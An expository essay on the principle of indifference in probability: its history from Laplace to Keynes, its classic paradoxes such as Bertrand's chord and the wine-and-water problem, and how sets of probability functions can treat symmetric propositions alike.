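# Treating equally possible propositions alike: the principle of indifference and imprecise credences

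## What the principle of indifference says

The principle of indifference is the rule that possibilities should get equal probabilities when the evidence favours none of them over the others. Suppose a prize lies behind one of three closed doors and you have no information about which. Most people would put the probability that it lies behind door 1 at 1/3, and the principle gives a reason for doing so. Your evidence supports no door more than any other, so all three should get the same probability, which must be 1/3 for the probabilities to add up to 1.

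The rule is almost as old as the mathematical theory of probability, which for a long time was based on it. It is now contentious because the same reasoning gives contradictory answers when the possibilities can be divided in several ways. Some philosophers and statisticians now describe a person's opinions with a set of probability functions instead of a single one, which lets them treat two propositions alike without assigning both the same single probability.

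### The terms

A proposition is anything that can be true or false, such as "the prize is behind door 1". A credence is a degree of confidence in a proposition, on a scale from 0 (certain it is false) to 1 (certain it is true).

A partition is a list of possibilities of which exactly one is true, and each item on the list is a cell. The three doors form a partition with three cells. "Door 1" and "some other door" also form a partition, with two cells. "Door 1 or door 2" and "door 2 or door 3" do not, since both are true if the prize is behind door 2.

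A probability function gives every proposition a number and meets two conditions. First, an impossible proposition gets 0, a certain one gets 1, and every other proposition gets a number from 0 to 1. Second, when two propositions cannot both be true, the probability that one or the other is true is the sum of their probabilities. A function that gives each door 1/3 must therefore give 2/3 to "door 1 or door 2". These conditions rule out giving 1/2 to each of the three doors, but they allow 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, so they are not enough to establish that each door should get 1/3.

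Two propositions are evidentially symmetric for you when your evidence supports neither more than the other. Older writers used "equipossible" to mean roughly this. Suppose a prize is behind one of three identical doors and you have no other evidence about where it is. Then "the prize is behind door 1" and "the prize is behind door 2" are evidentially symmetric for you. Footprints leading to door 2 would break the symmetry. The two propositions are not symmetric for the person who hid the prize, who knows where it is. "The prize is behind door 1" and "the prize is behind some other door" are not symmetric for you either, because the second covers two doors, each with as much support as door 1.

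### The rule

The philosopher Roger White gives the principle a compact form. Let P(p) be your credence in the proposition p. Then:

If p and q are evidentially symmetric, P(p) = P(q).

Suppose a partition has n cells, and any two of them are evidentially symmetric. By the principle, all n cells get the same credence, x. The cells exclude one another and one of them must be true, so their credences add up to 1. Hence nx = 1, and x = 1/n. A proposition that covers m of the n cells gets credence m/n, so with three doors, "door 1 or door 2" gets 2/3.

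On White's version of the principle, your credences in propositions should be equal if your evidence is symmetric between them. This leaves open which propositions are symmetric. Many statements of the principle go further. *Principles of Indifference* (Eva 2019) states it as the rule that someone with no relevant evidence will spread credence equally over all the outcomes under consideration, and adds that most philosophers reject it because of the paradoxes. This stronger version assumes that a lack of evidence makes all the possibilities you recognise symmetric. *Indifference to Anti-Humean Chances* (Gallow) points out that White and John Maynard Keynes hold only the weaker principle, while Richard Pettigrew argues for the stronger one. An example in which equal division goes wrong counts against White's version only if the evidence really is symmetric between the possibilities in it.

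Both versions are constraints on belief, not claims about objective chance, which is the tendency of a physical set-up to produce one result or another. The prize is already in place, so the chance that it lies behind door 1, if there is such a chance, is now either 0 or 1, but a credence of 1/3 can still be right for you. Similarly, if you know that a coin is bent but not which side the bend favours, the principle gives heads a credence of 1/2, even though you are sure that the chance of heads is not 1/2.

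### From Laplace to Keynes

Early users of the rule did not always distinguish belief from chance. In a memorandum of 1678, Gottfried Leibniz claimed that equipossible cases have the same probability and that metaphysics could prove this. According to van Fraassen (1989), in *Indifference*, formulations of this kind shifted between "we have no reason" to expect one case over another, which concerns our information, and "there is no reason" for one to happen over another, which concerns nature.

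In the 1730s, the mathematician Daniel Bernoulli relied on the principle to argue that the arrangement of the planets' orbits could not be due to chance. The orbits of the six planets then known all lay within 7.5 degrees of the plane of the sun's equator, out of a possible 90. Bernoulli took the probability of this to be 7.5/90, or 1/12, for one planet, and 1/12 to the sixth power, about 3 in 10 million, for all six. He had no record of how often solar systems turn out one way or another. He got the 1/12 by treating equal ranges of angle as equally probable, and he multiplied because he assumed that the planets' orbits were independent of one another.

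Such reasoning sometimes yields a true prediction, and van Fraassen gives the best-known example. In the eighteenth century, the naturalist Buffon considered a needle dropped on a floor ruled with parallel lines. If the lines are two needle-lengths apart, uniform probabilities for the needle's position and angle give it a probability of 1/π, about 0.32, of touching a line. Experiments agree very well with this prediction, but the agreement depends on how people drop needles. If a machine always laid them at right angles to the lines, they would touch a line half the time, and an observer who knew nothing of the machine would still calculate 1/π.

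The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gave the classic statement of the older theory in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1814; English translation 1902). He defined probability as the number of favourable cases divided by the number of all cases, provided that the cases are "equally possible", which he explained as cases that we are "equally undecided about". One of his illustrations has the same structure as the three doors. One of three urns, A, B and C, holds only black balls, and the other two hold only white. If you do not know which is which, the probability of drawing a black ball from C is 1/3. Learning that A holds white balls raises it to 1/2, and learning that B does too raises it to 1, although only your knowledge of the urns has changed.

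Critics charged that the definition is circular. In *Science and Hypothesis* (1902), Henri Poincaré asked for the probability that at least one of two dice shows a six. Counting each die separately gives 36 cases, 11 of them favourable. Counting only the combinations of points gives 21 cases, 6 of them favourable. To prefer 11/36 to 6/21, one has to add that the cases must be equally probable, and Poincaré complained that we then "define the probable by the probable". Laplace knew of the difficulty, since he called assessing unequal cases one of the most delicate points in the theory. His gloss does not quite remove it, because if being "equally undecided" about two cases just means having the same credence in both, the definition is still circular, with credence in place of probability.

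White's version avoids the circularity because its condition concerns what the evidence supports, so equal credence is a conclusion and not part of the definition. But it requires some grasp of evidential support before we assign any numbers, and people can disagree about that support.

The German physiologist Johannes von Kries made a more radical criticism in 1886. *The Principle of Indifference*, a short history of the rule, credits him with first stating it explicitly as a principle and with its old name, the principle of insufficient reason. He named it in order to reject it as a foundation for numerical probabilities. In the chapter that Niall (2023) translated as *The Meaning of Probability Statements*, one of his examples is whether elements found on earth also exist on a distant star. Someone who knows nothing about the star has no reason to favour yes over no, but von Kries denied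 that this ignorance justifies a numerical probability. He thought probability statements express some knowledge of objective relations. For a coin or a die, as Rosenthal explains in *Range Conception, Arbitrary Functions and Related Modern Approaches to Probability*, equal possibility therefore depends partly on the object's physics.

The present name comes from Keynes, who replaced "insufficient reason" with "indifference" in *A Treatise on Probability* in 1921.

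### Two urns

Von Kries's complaint suggests that evidence can be symmetric in very different ways, and two cases from White isolate the difference. In the first, someone draws a marble at random from an urn that you know holds five black and five white marbles. In the second, the marble comes from an urn about which you know only that its marbles are black or white. In both cases your evidence supports neither colour more than the other, so the principle gives each a credence of 1/2.

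You reach that answer differently for the two urns, however. With the known urn, you can start from the individual marbles. There are ten and your evidence favours none of them, so each gets 1/10 and the five black ones together get 5/10. Jacob Bernoulli reasoned about urns in this way in a book published in 1713. With the unknown urn, you don't know how many marbles are black, so you have to apply the principle directly to the two colours.

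The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) distinguishes the weight of evidence, which is how much there is, from its balance, which is the way it leans. Evidence can balance because there is too little of it or because parts of it conflict, as when one witness reports a black marble and another, equally reliable, reports a white one. Under White's version of the principle, balance alone determines the credence. Someone who accepts 1/2 for the known urn may well hesitate over the unknown one.

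For the known urn, a separate rule gives the same answer. If you know the chance of an outcome, your credence in the outcome should equal that chance. David Lewis, who called this rule the Principal Principle, tested it in *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance* (1980) on a coin whose centre of mass is off-centre. The coin has landed heads 86 times in 100 tosses, and thousands of tosses of its duplicates came up heads about 90% of the time. Lewis held that if you nevertheless remain sure that the chance of heads on the next toss is 50%, your credence in heads should still be 50%, since the tossing record bears on the outcome only by bearing on the chance. The rule has an exception, and Meacham's *Three Proposals Regarding a Theory of Chance* (2005) gives the example of a reliable crystal ball. If the ball shows the coin landing heads, you should be nearly certain of heads whatever the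 chance. Lewis later replaced the principle with a variant, but the simple rule is enough for ordinary cases like the known urn. It gives no answer for the unknown urn, where you do not know the chance.

### Learning

Credences should also change with evidence, and the standard rule for this is conditionalisation. If you learn a proposition E and nothing else, your new credence in X should be your old credence in X-and-E divided by your old credence in E:

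P(X given E) = P(X and E) / P(E).

Suppose you learn that the prize is not behind door 3. Your credence in that was 2/3, and your credence that the prize was behind door 1 (and so not behind door 3) was 1/3. Your new credence in door 1 is 1/3 divided by 2/3, or 1/2. Laplace's urns give the same figures. The calculation assumes you learn nothing else. In the Monty Hall puzzle, a host who knows where the prize is opens an empty door after you have picked one, and the host's choice of door is itself evidence.

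### Sets of probability functions

Everything so far assumes that your credence in a proposition is a single number, called a sharp credence. That can seem too demanding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of the proposition that the world will have warmed by more than four degrees by 2080. If you choose 0.75, it may be hard to say why you didn't choose 0.75001. An alternative is to describe your whole state of opinion by a set of probability functions, which van Fraassen named a representor. Each function is a member of the set, which the Encyclopedia compares to a committee whose members' opinions collectively represent yours. The values that the members give to a proposition form its spread.

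Here is a small representor for the three doors. The last column applies conditionalisation to each member separately, which is the usual way of updating a set. (Any member that gave E a probability of 0 drops out.)

| Member | Door 1 | Door 2 | Door 3 | Door 1, after learning that it is not door 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 2/3 |
| B | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| C | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

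The spread for door 1 starts as 1/4 and 1/2, and after the news it is 1/3, 1/2 and 2/3. The philosopher Isaac Levi insisted that a person may know their own mind perfectly well and still have an opinion that no single number represents. The members of a spread need not be guesses at an exact credence that you have but cannot identify.

An urn that the economist Daniel Ellsberg made famous in 1961 combines White's two cases. It holds ninety marbles, thirty of them red and the rest blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. You know the chance of red, so every member of your representor should give it 1/3. The spread for blue can run from 0 to 2/3, and so can the spread for yellow. These spreads don't show that blue and yellow add up to 2/3 in each member. For example, a member that gives blue 1/6 must give yellow 1/2. Blue and yellow have the same spread, but a member gives them equal credence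 only if it gives each 1/3. With sets of credences, "treating alike" can therefore mean giving two propositions the same spread or giving them equal credence within each member.

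## Where equal division gives contradictory answers

The three doors are an easy case because there is only one obvious way to list the possibilities. In many other cases there are two or more. Your evidence seems to favour no item over another within any of the lists, but dividing your credence equally gives the same proposition different credences depending on which list you use. The logician George Boole, the mathematician Joseph Bertrand and von Kries found most of the classic examples in the nineteenth century, and Keynes worked through them in one chapter of *A Treatise on Probability*. Equal division does not fail for the same reason in all of them, so a repair that works for one may not work for another.

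### Coarse and fine lists

Suppose you know nothing about the colour of a book. It is either red or not red, and you have no evidence for either, so you give each a credence of 1/2. But you could reason the same way about "the book is black" and "the book is blue". If the book has only one colour, at most one of "red", "black" and "blue" can be true, so the probability that one of them is true would be 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/2, which is more than 1.

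You can avoid the impossible total by putting the colours on a single list. With red, black, blue and "some other colour", red gets 1/4. If you then think of green and add it, red drops to 1/5, although you have learned nothing about the book.

One reply is that "red" and "not red" are not symmetric, because "not red" covers many colours, just as "some other door" covers two doors. With the doors, however, you can count the possibilities and give each 1/3. Keynes objected that the alternatives to a given colour have no definite number. Another reply he considered is that knowing that colours exclude one another already counts as evidence. He answered that if such general knowledge made the principle inapplicable, the principle would apply only where we know nothing about either the subject or the predicate, and would be useless in practice.

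Another of Keynes's examples uses only one colour. Suppose you know nothing about an object, and so give credence 1/2 to both "it is red" and "it is a red book". Your credence that the object is a book, given that it is red, is then 1/2 divided by 1/2, which is 1. You would be certain that if the object is red, it is a book.

Some writers accepted a probability of 1/2 for any proposition they knew nothing about. The economist William Stanley Jevons gave that value to "a Platythliptic Coefficient is positive" because he thought no other probability was reasonable. Keynes asked whether Jevons would also have given 1/2 to the claim that the coefficient is a perfect cube, and suspected that the word "positive" had made 1/2 seem natural.

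The examples so far all pair a proposition with its bare denial, but Keynes's next example produces a contradiction without one. You know that a man lives in France, Great Britain or Ireland, and you know nothing about the countries' areas or populations. The principle gives each country 1/3. But Great Britain and Ireland make up the British Isles, and you have no more reason to think that he lives there than in France, so the principle also gives France 1/2. If you divide France into north and south and keep the British Isles whole, France gets 2/3.

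Keynes thought it implausible that the number of parts you can name in a place is evidence of how many people live there. If he is right, knowing that the British Isles have two parts gives you no reason to prefer the list of three to the list of two. Each list's credences add up to 1, but France gets a credence of 1/2 on the list of two and 1/3 on the list of three.

### The same quantity on different scales

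If the set of possibilities is finite, always using the finest list might settle such disputes. A continuous quantity, such as a length, has no finest list, because you can divide any interval again. People who apply the principle to such a quantity usually give it a flat distribution, in which intervals of equal width get equal credence.

Van Fraassen's best-known example is a factory that makes identical cubes. *The Principle of Indifference and Imprecise Probability* (Rinard 2014) restates it in feet. All you know is that the side of a cube is at most 2 feet long. The length is either at most 1 foot or between 1 and 2 feet, so each of these gets probability 1/2. But this is equivalent to knowing that each face has an area of at most 4 square feet. That range divides into four bands, each 1 square foot wide, so each band gets 1/4. A side is at most 1 foot long exactly when a face is at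 most 1 square foot, so the same proposition gets both 1/2 and 1/4. Van Fraassen added a third description by volume, which is at most 8 cubic feet in Rinard's units and gives the proposition 1/8.

The contradiction arises because squaring turns equal intervals of length into unequal intervals of area. Sides from 0 to 1 foot give areas from 0 to 1 square foot, but sides from 1 to 2 feet give areas from 1 to 4 square feet, an interval three times as wide. If your distribution is flat over lengths from 0 to 2 feet, your credence that the side is at most x feet is x/2. Your credence that the area is at most a square feet is then √a/2, because the area is at most a exactly when the side is at most √a. The four bands of area, each 1 square foot wide, therefore get credences of about 0.50, 0.21, 0.16 and 0.13, whereas a flat distribution over area would give each 0.25.

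Changing from feet to inches causes no such trouble, since it multiplies every interval by the same factor. Keynes put the general point in two formulas. If a quantity lies somewhere between a and b, a flat distribution gives it this probability of lying between c and d:

(d − c) / (b − a).

If f is a function that always rises or always falls as the quantity grows, a flat distribution over f gives the same proposition a probability of

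(f(d) − f(c)) / (f(b) − f(a)).

The formulas agree for every choice of c and d only if f multiplies the quantity by a constant and perhaps adds another constant, so they disagree for some choices when f squares or inverts the quantity.

In von Kries's example, you know only that the specific volume of a substance, which is the volume that a unit of its mass takes up, lies between 1 and 3. A flat distribution over specific volume gives a probability of 1/2 that it is at most 2. Density is 1 divided by specific volume, so it lies between 1/3 and 1. The specific volume is at most 2 exactly when the density is at least 1/2, but a flat distribution over density gives that a probability of (1 − 1/2) / (1 − 1/3), or 3/4.

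Keynes traced the difficulty to measurement. Substances have a definite order, from most to least tightly packed. Specific volume and density both assign numbers to that order, but the order does not determine which set of numbers we should treat as evenly spaced.

In the cube case, someone might still argue that length is more basic than area. The philosopher Michael Huemer, in *Explanationist Aid for the Theory of Inductive Logic*, uses explanatory priority to choose between descriptions. It is much harder to find a difference in priority in the wine-and-water problem, which goes back to the mathematician Richard von Mises.

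A glass contains only wine and water, and the ratio of wine to water is between 1/3 and 3. The possible ratios cover an interval of width 8/3, and the ratios up to 2 cover a width of 5/3, so a flat distribution gives a probability of 5/8 that there is at most twice as much wine as water. The ratio of water to wine also lies between 1/3 and 3, and there is at most twice as much wine as water exactly when this ratio is at least 1/2. The ratios from 1/2 to 3 cover a width of 5/2, so a flat distribution over the ratio of water to wine gives the same event a probability of 15/16.

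In the philosopher John Norton's version, the ratio of wine to water lies between 1/2 and 2. His central point is that exchanging the words "wine" and "water" leaves the description of what you know unchanged. Norton (2008) argued in *Ignorance and Indifference* that any feature you might cite in favour of the ratio of wine to water has an exact counterpart for the ratio of water to wine. Von Mises's original range, from 1:1 to 2:1, lacked this symmetry.

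Requiring a distribution to treat wine and water alike does not settle the probability, because many distributions do. One is flat over wine's share of the mixture. That share lies between 1/4 and 3/4, and there is at most twice as much wine as water when it is at most 2/3, so the probability is (2/3 − 1/4) / (1/2), or 5/6. Another is flat over the logarithm of the ratio of wine to water and gives about 0.82. Norton showed how to construct any number of others.

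### Bertrand's chord

A chord is a straight line between two points on a circle. Suppose someone draws one at random in a circle of radius 1. Bertrand found three answers for the probability that the chord is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle.

One way to choose the chord is by its ends. We can fix one end and turn the triangle so that one corner sits there. The corners divide the circle into three equal arcs, and the chord is longer than a side exactly when its other end falls on the arc opposite the fixed corner. If the other end is equally likely to fall anywhere on the circle, the probability is 1/3.

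*By its distance from the centre.* A chord in a given direction can be any distance from 0 to 1 from the centre. Each side of the triangle is at a distance of 1/2, and nearer chords are longer. If all distances are equally probable, the answer is 1/2.

The chord can be chosen by its midpoint, which can lie anywhere inside the circle. The chord is longer than a side exactly when its midpoint lies inside a circle with the same centre and half the radius. That smaller circle has a quarter of the area, so if equal areas are equally probable, the answer is 1/4.

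The three ways of drawing the chord correspond to three scales for one quantity. A chord's length depends only on its distance from the centre. The area within a given distance of the centre grows with the square of that distance, so a flat distribution over midpoints is flat over the squared distance. The answers 1/2 and 1/4 therefore differ for the same reason that length and area give different answers in the cube factory. Choosing the ends gives a flat distribution over the angle between the radii to those ends. That angle can be anything up to 180 degrees, and the chord is longer than the triangle's side when the angle exceeds 120 degrees.

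Buffon's needle has the same ambiguity. The answer of 1/π comes from a flat distribution over the needle's angle. You could instead describe the needle by how far one end lies from the other, measured across the lines, which ranges from one needle-length on one side to one needle-length on the other. Van Fraassen calculated that a flat distribution over that distance gives the needle a probability of 1/4 of touching a line. He pointed out that the angle is the better choice because it gives the same answer however you turn the floor. But the successful prediction still needed more than a lack of reasons to favour one position over another.

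Bertrand blamed the infinite number of chords and thought the question badly posed. Infinity cannot be the whole explanation, since three countries are enough to produce a contradiction. His second point is stronger, and many later writers have agreed with it. But van Fraassen saw that it does not defend the principle. To pose the question well, you would have to say which quantity has the flat distribution. Anyone who already knows that does not need the principle of indifference, which was meant to supply a distribution when such information is missing.

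### Predicting the next toss

In the cases so far, the rival answers concern what you should believe now, but the next contradiction can stay hidden until you learn something. Suppose you know only that a coin lands heads or tails, and you are about to see two tosses. You might give each of the four possible sequences 1/4. Or you might give each possible number of heads (two, one or none) 1/3. One head can come from either heads-tails or tails-heads, so each of those sequences then gets 1/6.

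*Gruesome predictions* (Neth 2026) compares these two starting points with a stranger one, using emeralds that may be green or blue. The stranger one relies on the philosopher Nelson Goodman's invented word "grue". In a series of two emeralds, the first is grue if it is green and the second is grue if it is blue. If heads stands for green and tails for blue, heads-tails has two grue tosses, tails-heads has none, and the other two sequences have one each. You could again give each number of grue tosses a probability of 1/3.

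| Result of two tosses | Equal weight on each sequence | Equal weight on each number of heads | Equal weight on each number of grue tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Heads, tails | 1/4 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| Tails, heads | 1/4 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| Tails, tails | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Heads on the second toss, given heads on the first | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

All three starting points give heads a credence of 1/2 on the first toss, and also on the second before you have seen the first. But depending on the starting point, seeing heads on the first toss should leave your credence in heads on the second unchanged, raise it or lower it.

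The gap widens as the evidence grows. Suppose the coin has landed heads ten times in ten tosses. There are 1,024 possible sequences of ten tosses and 2,048 of eleven. With equal weight on sequences, ten heads in a row has a probability of 1/1,024 and eleven in a row has 1/2,048. Dividing the second by the first gives your credence in another head:

(1/2,048) / (1/1,024) = 1/2.

With equal weight on numbers of heads, ten tosses can give eleven different numbers, from 0 to 10, so ten heads has a probability of 1/11. Eleven tosses can give twelve different numbers, so eleven heads has a probability of 1/12. Your credence in another head is now

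(1/12) / (1/11) = 11/12, or about 0.92.

For any n, the same division gives a probability of (n+1)/(n+2) for heads on the next toss after n heads in n tosses. This is Laplace's rule of succession. *The Rule of Succession* (Zabell 1989) gives the general form, (r+1)/(m+2) after r successes in m trials, so seven heads in ten tosses give 8/12. Laplace derived the rule by treating every value of the coin's unknown chance of heads, from 0 to 1, as equally probable. The Swiss mathematicians Pierre Prevost and Simon L'Huilier derived it in 1799 for draws from a finite urn, giving equal weight to every possible proportion of colours. Zabell explains that the results coincide because both methods assign the same probability to any given sequence of draws until the urn is empty.

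Taking recorded history to be 5,000 years, or 1,826,213 days, Laplace used the rule to give odds of 1,826,214 to 1 that the sun would rise the next day. The rule gives much lower probabilities to general laws. After n successes in a row, the probability that a whole series of N trials will consist of successes is (n+1)/(N+1). After ten heads, the probability that the first hundred tosses will all be heads is 11/101, about 0.11. Zabell reports that when the philosopher C. D. Broad drew attention to this in 1918, people saw it as a serious setback for attempts to justify induction by probability.

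Much worse, equal weight on sequences rules out learning from experience, as Boole was the first to note. If you have examined 99 of 100 emeralds and all were green, your credence that the last is green is still 1/2. Yet sequences form a finer list than numbers of heads, and in some cases the finer list is clearly the better choice. Von Kries imagined two cards from different packs lying face down. You turn one over and it is black. Most people would say that the other is black with probability 1/2, which is what equal weight on the four combinations gives. Equal weight on the number of black cards would give 2/3. Keynes, who reported the example, sided with the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce in preferring the finer list, even though it rules out learning from experience.

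### Infinitely many tickets

When the list of possibilities is infinite, the principle may give no answer at all. Suppose a lottery has one ticket for every positive whole number, and there is no evidence for any ticket over another. The principle then requires the same credence for every ticket. If that credence is above 0, however small, the credences for enough tickets will add up to more than 1. At one millionth each, for instance, 1,000,001 tickets are enough.

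That leaves a credence of 0 for every ticket. Whether this is possible depends on how we add infinitely many probabilities. The conditions on a probability function include a rule for adding the probabilities of finitely many propositions that exclude one another. Mathematicians usually also require countable additivity, which extends this rule to an infinite sequence of such propositions. The probability that one of them is true must then equal the limit of the running total of their probabilities. If every ticket has a credence of 0, the running total is always 0, but the probability that some ticket wins is 1. So no countably additive probability function gives every ticket the same credence.

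The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti kept the equal shares and gave up countable additivity. Howson (2024), in *Beyond finite additivity*, recounts that de Finetti thought the axiom wrong precisely because it forbids a uniform distribution over an infinite lottery. Without it, each ticket can have a probability of 0 while the whole lottery has a probability of 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *God's Lottery* takes its title from a version by the philosophers Storrs McCall and D. M. Armstrong, in which the prize is eternal salvation and players choose between tickets 1 to 100 and tickets 101 to 1,000,000. The second bundle looks far better, but on de Finetti's approach both have a probability of 0.

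The mathematician Lester Dubins identified another problem, which Howson calls strongly paradoxical. Suppose a fair coin decides between this lottery and a rigged one, in which ticket 1 wins with a probability of 1/2, ticket 2 with 1/4, ticket 3 with 1/8 and so on. Before the draw, your credence that the lottery is rigged is 1/2. Then you learn the winning number. Whatever it is, it had a probability of 0 in the fair lottery and more than 0 in the rigged one, so conditionalisation makes you certain that the lottery was rigged. You know before the draw that this will happen, yet your credence at that point is still 1/2.

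Some mathematicians and philosophers avoid zero shares by using infinitesimals, numbers that are greater than 0 but smaller than every ordinary positive number. Credences are then no longer ordinary numbers between 0 and 1.

Infinite lists also produce rival answers. Norton, in *The Material Theory of Induction*, starts from the idea that if an infinite lottery favours no ticket, it should not matter how we number the tickets. The odd-numbered and even-numbered tickets can swap labels one for one, so each set gets probability 1/2. We can also sort the tickets into four sets by taking every fourth number, so that the first set contains 1, 5, 9 and so on. These four sets can swap labels too, so each gets 1/4. But we can then renumber the tickets so that the first set has all the odd numbers and the other three share the even numbers. The first set now gets 1/2, although it contains the same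 tickets that got 1/4 before. Giving up countable additivity does not help, because the argument adds only four probabilities.

### One proposition in two partitions

All these contradictions have a common structure. Norton describes it as redescribing the outcomes, usually by merging two of them or splitting one, and then applying the principle a second time. Some proposition covers m of the n cells in one partition and k of the j cells in another. If the cells of each partition are evidentially symmetric, the principle gives the proposition a credence of both m/n and k/j, and the two fractions differ.

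France is one of three cells in one division and one of two in another. "The side is at most 1 foot" covers one of two equal intervals of length and one of four equal intervals of area. The wine and water example also needs only finitely many intervals. "At most twice as much wine as water" covers five of eight equal intervals of the wine-to-water ratio and fifteen of sixteen equal intervals of the water-to-wine ratio.

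Such a pair of partitions produces a contradiction only if the cells within each partition are evidentially symmetric, evidentially symmetric propositions must get the same numerical credence, and credences must obey the rules of probability. Most critics blame the principle of indifference. Norton considers it nearly a platitude that we should not believe one thing more than another without a reason, and instead blames the assumption that a probability function can represent complete ignorance.

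## What "treating alike" can mean

If your state of opinion is a single probability function, the assumption that evidentially symmetric propositions must get the same number has only one meaning. If your state of opinion is a set of functions, "the same" can apply to each function, to the set as a whole, or only to the values that the set gives each proposition.

*The Principles of Probability* (2025) states the principle of indifference in a form that shows where these readings differ. Suppose you swap the names "door 1" and "door 2" throughout a description of everything you know about the three doors. If the new description is equivalent to the old one, your evidence hasn't changed, so your probabilities shouldn't change either. But the swap turns "the prize is behind door 1" into "the prize is behind door 2", so the two must have the same probability. With a representor, this reasoning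 shows only that the set as a whole should stay the same when the names are swapped. It leaves open whether each member must also stay the same.

### Three conditions on a representor

We can write a probability function for the doors as a list of three values. The function (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) gives 0.5 to door 1, 0.3 to door 2 and 0.2 to door 3. Swapping doors 1 and 2 turns it into (0.3, 0.5, 0.2).

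Suppose that all the cells of a partition are evidentially symmetric. A representor could treat them alike by meeting any of these conditions:

- Equal in every member: each member gives all the cells the same value.
- Symmetric set: if a function is a member, so is every function that you can make from it by swapping cells.
- Same spread: the values that the members give to one cell are, taken together, the values that they give to any other cell.

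The small representor whose members each gave one door 1/2 and the other two 1/4 is a symmetric set, since swapping any two doors turns each member into itself or another member. Every door has the same spread, but no member gives all three doors the same value.

If every member of a representor gives all the cells the same value, the representor is a symmetric set. Swapping two cells leaves each member unchanged, so the swapped function is already in the set.

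A symmetric set always gives the cells the same spread. If some member gives door 1 the value r, swapping doors 1 and 2 in that member produces a function that gives door 2 the value r. This function is also in the set, because the set is symmetric. Every value in the spread of door 1 is therefore in the spread of door 2, and the same argument with the doors exchanged shows the converse. Rinard uses this reasoning to derive a consequence of a principle that the philosopher James Joyce proposed in 2010, which requires a symmetric set whenever you have no more reason to believe one cell than another.

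If the representor has only one member, each spread contains a single value. When the spreads are the same, that member, and so every member, gives all the cells the same value. The three conditions are then equivalent, so someone who assumes sharp credences has no reason to distinguish them.

### How the conditions come apart

A set of credence functions can be symmetric even if its members don't give every cell the same value. Suppose a set contains just two functions, which assign (0.4, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.4) to heads and tails. Swapping heads and tails turns each function into the other, so the set is symmetric, but neither function gives heads and tails the same value.

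If there are only two cells and they have the same spread, the set must be symmetric. A member that gives heads the value r must give tails 1 − r. Because the spreads are the same, some member gives tails r and therefore heads 1 − r, which is the swapped function. The two conditions can differ only when there are at least three cells.

Rotating the values of (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) around the doors gives two more functions, (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.2, 0.5). Across the three functions, each door has the spread {0.2, 0.3, 0.5}. Yet the set of all three is not symmetric, because swapping doors 1 and 2 in (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) produces (0.3, 0.5, 0.2), which is not in the set.

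The missing functions make a difference to gambles. Suppose that one gamble pays $2 if the prize is behind door 1, $1 if it is behind door 2 and nothing if it is behind door 3. Its twin exchanges the payoffs for doors 1 and 2. The expectation of a gamble is its average payoff, with each payoff weighted by its probability, and each member gives its own expectation:

| Member | Gamble paying (2, 1, 0) | Gamble paying (1, 2, 0) |
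|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| (0.3, 0.2, 0.5) | 0.8 | 0.7 |

The lowest expectation is 0.8 for the first gamble and 0.7 for its twin, although the two differ only in which door goes with which payoff. The values differ because the members' favourites and runners-up follow a fixed rotation: door 1 then 2, door 2 then 3, and door 3 then 1. No member has door 2 as its favourite and door 1 as its runner-up, the order that would give the twin its highest expectation. Adding mixtures of the three members would leave both lowest values unchanged, because the expectation under a mixture always lies between the expectations under the functions mixed.

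Two propositions can also have the same spread when the evidence doesn't support them equally. In the cube factory, you know only that the area of a face is at most 4 square feet. The vacuous set contains every probability function over the possible areas, so the spread for "the area is between 1 and 2" is the whole interval from 0 to 1. "The area is between 1 and 4" has the same spread. But an area between 1 and 2 is also between 1 and 4, so every member of the set gives the second proposition at least as much probability as the first, and some give it more.

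This can happen even when the propositions don't overlap. Suppose the set has three members, which assign doors 1, 2 and 3 the credences (0.4, 0.2, 0.4), (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.2, 0.6). Doors 1 and 2 both have the spread {0.2, 0.4}, but the first member assigns door 1 a higher credence than door 2, and the other two assign them equal credences.

So two propositions can have the same spread without being equally likely. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a proposition's set of values does not adequately represent your belief in it, because the values leave out how the members connect one proposition with another. Goodsell and Nebel, in *Symmetry, Invariance, and Imprecise Probability*, defend a principle that explains why the same spread is not enough. If two propositions are equally likely, they should stay equally likely when we add to both a third proposition incompatible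 with each, or remove from both a part they share. Suppose "between 1 and 2" and "between 1 and 4" were equally likely. If we remove the shared part, "between 1 and 2", then "between 2 and 4" would have to be as likely as an impossible proposition. But "between 2 and 4" has a spread from 0 to 1, and an impossible proposition gets 0 from every member. This problem doesn't arise when every member gives the two propositions equal values, because equal numbers stay equal when we add the same number to both or subtract it from both.

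### Equal confidence and incomparability

A natural way to compare propositions with a representor is to require its members to agree. You are more confident in one proposition than in another if every member gives it a higher value, and equally confident in the two if every member gives them the same value. If some members give the first a higher value and others give the second a higher value, the two are incomparable for you.

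If a set of credence functions is symmetric, any two cells of the partition either have equal credence in every function or are incomparable, so the set never ranks one above the other, even weakly. If one function gives door 1 more credence than door 2, the set also contains the function with those two credences swapped.

Equal confidence and incomparability can look much the same to an observer, because in both cases you favour neither proposition. The philosopher Mark Kaplan, whom the Encyclopedia quotes, drew the corresponding distinction for preferences. If you are indifferent between two options, your lack of preference comes from "a determination that they are equally preferable", whereas if you are undecided, you have made no such determination.

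A behaviourist may reply that being indifferent between two options is no different from being undecided. When you have to choose, you will take one of them, and we can count you as rating it at least as highly as the other. The usual answer is to add a small bonus to one option. Any bonus should break the tie if you were indifferent, but a small one may leave you undecided if you were undecided before.

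Suppose that the spread for a proposition A runs from 0.3 to 0.7. You can have a ticket that pays $100 if A is true, or a ticket that pays $100 if A is false together with $1 for certain. For a member that gives A the probability p, the expectation of the ticket on A exceeds that of the alternative by

100p − (100(1 − p) + 1) = 200p − 101 dollars.

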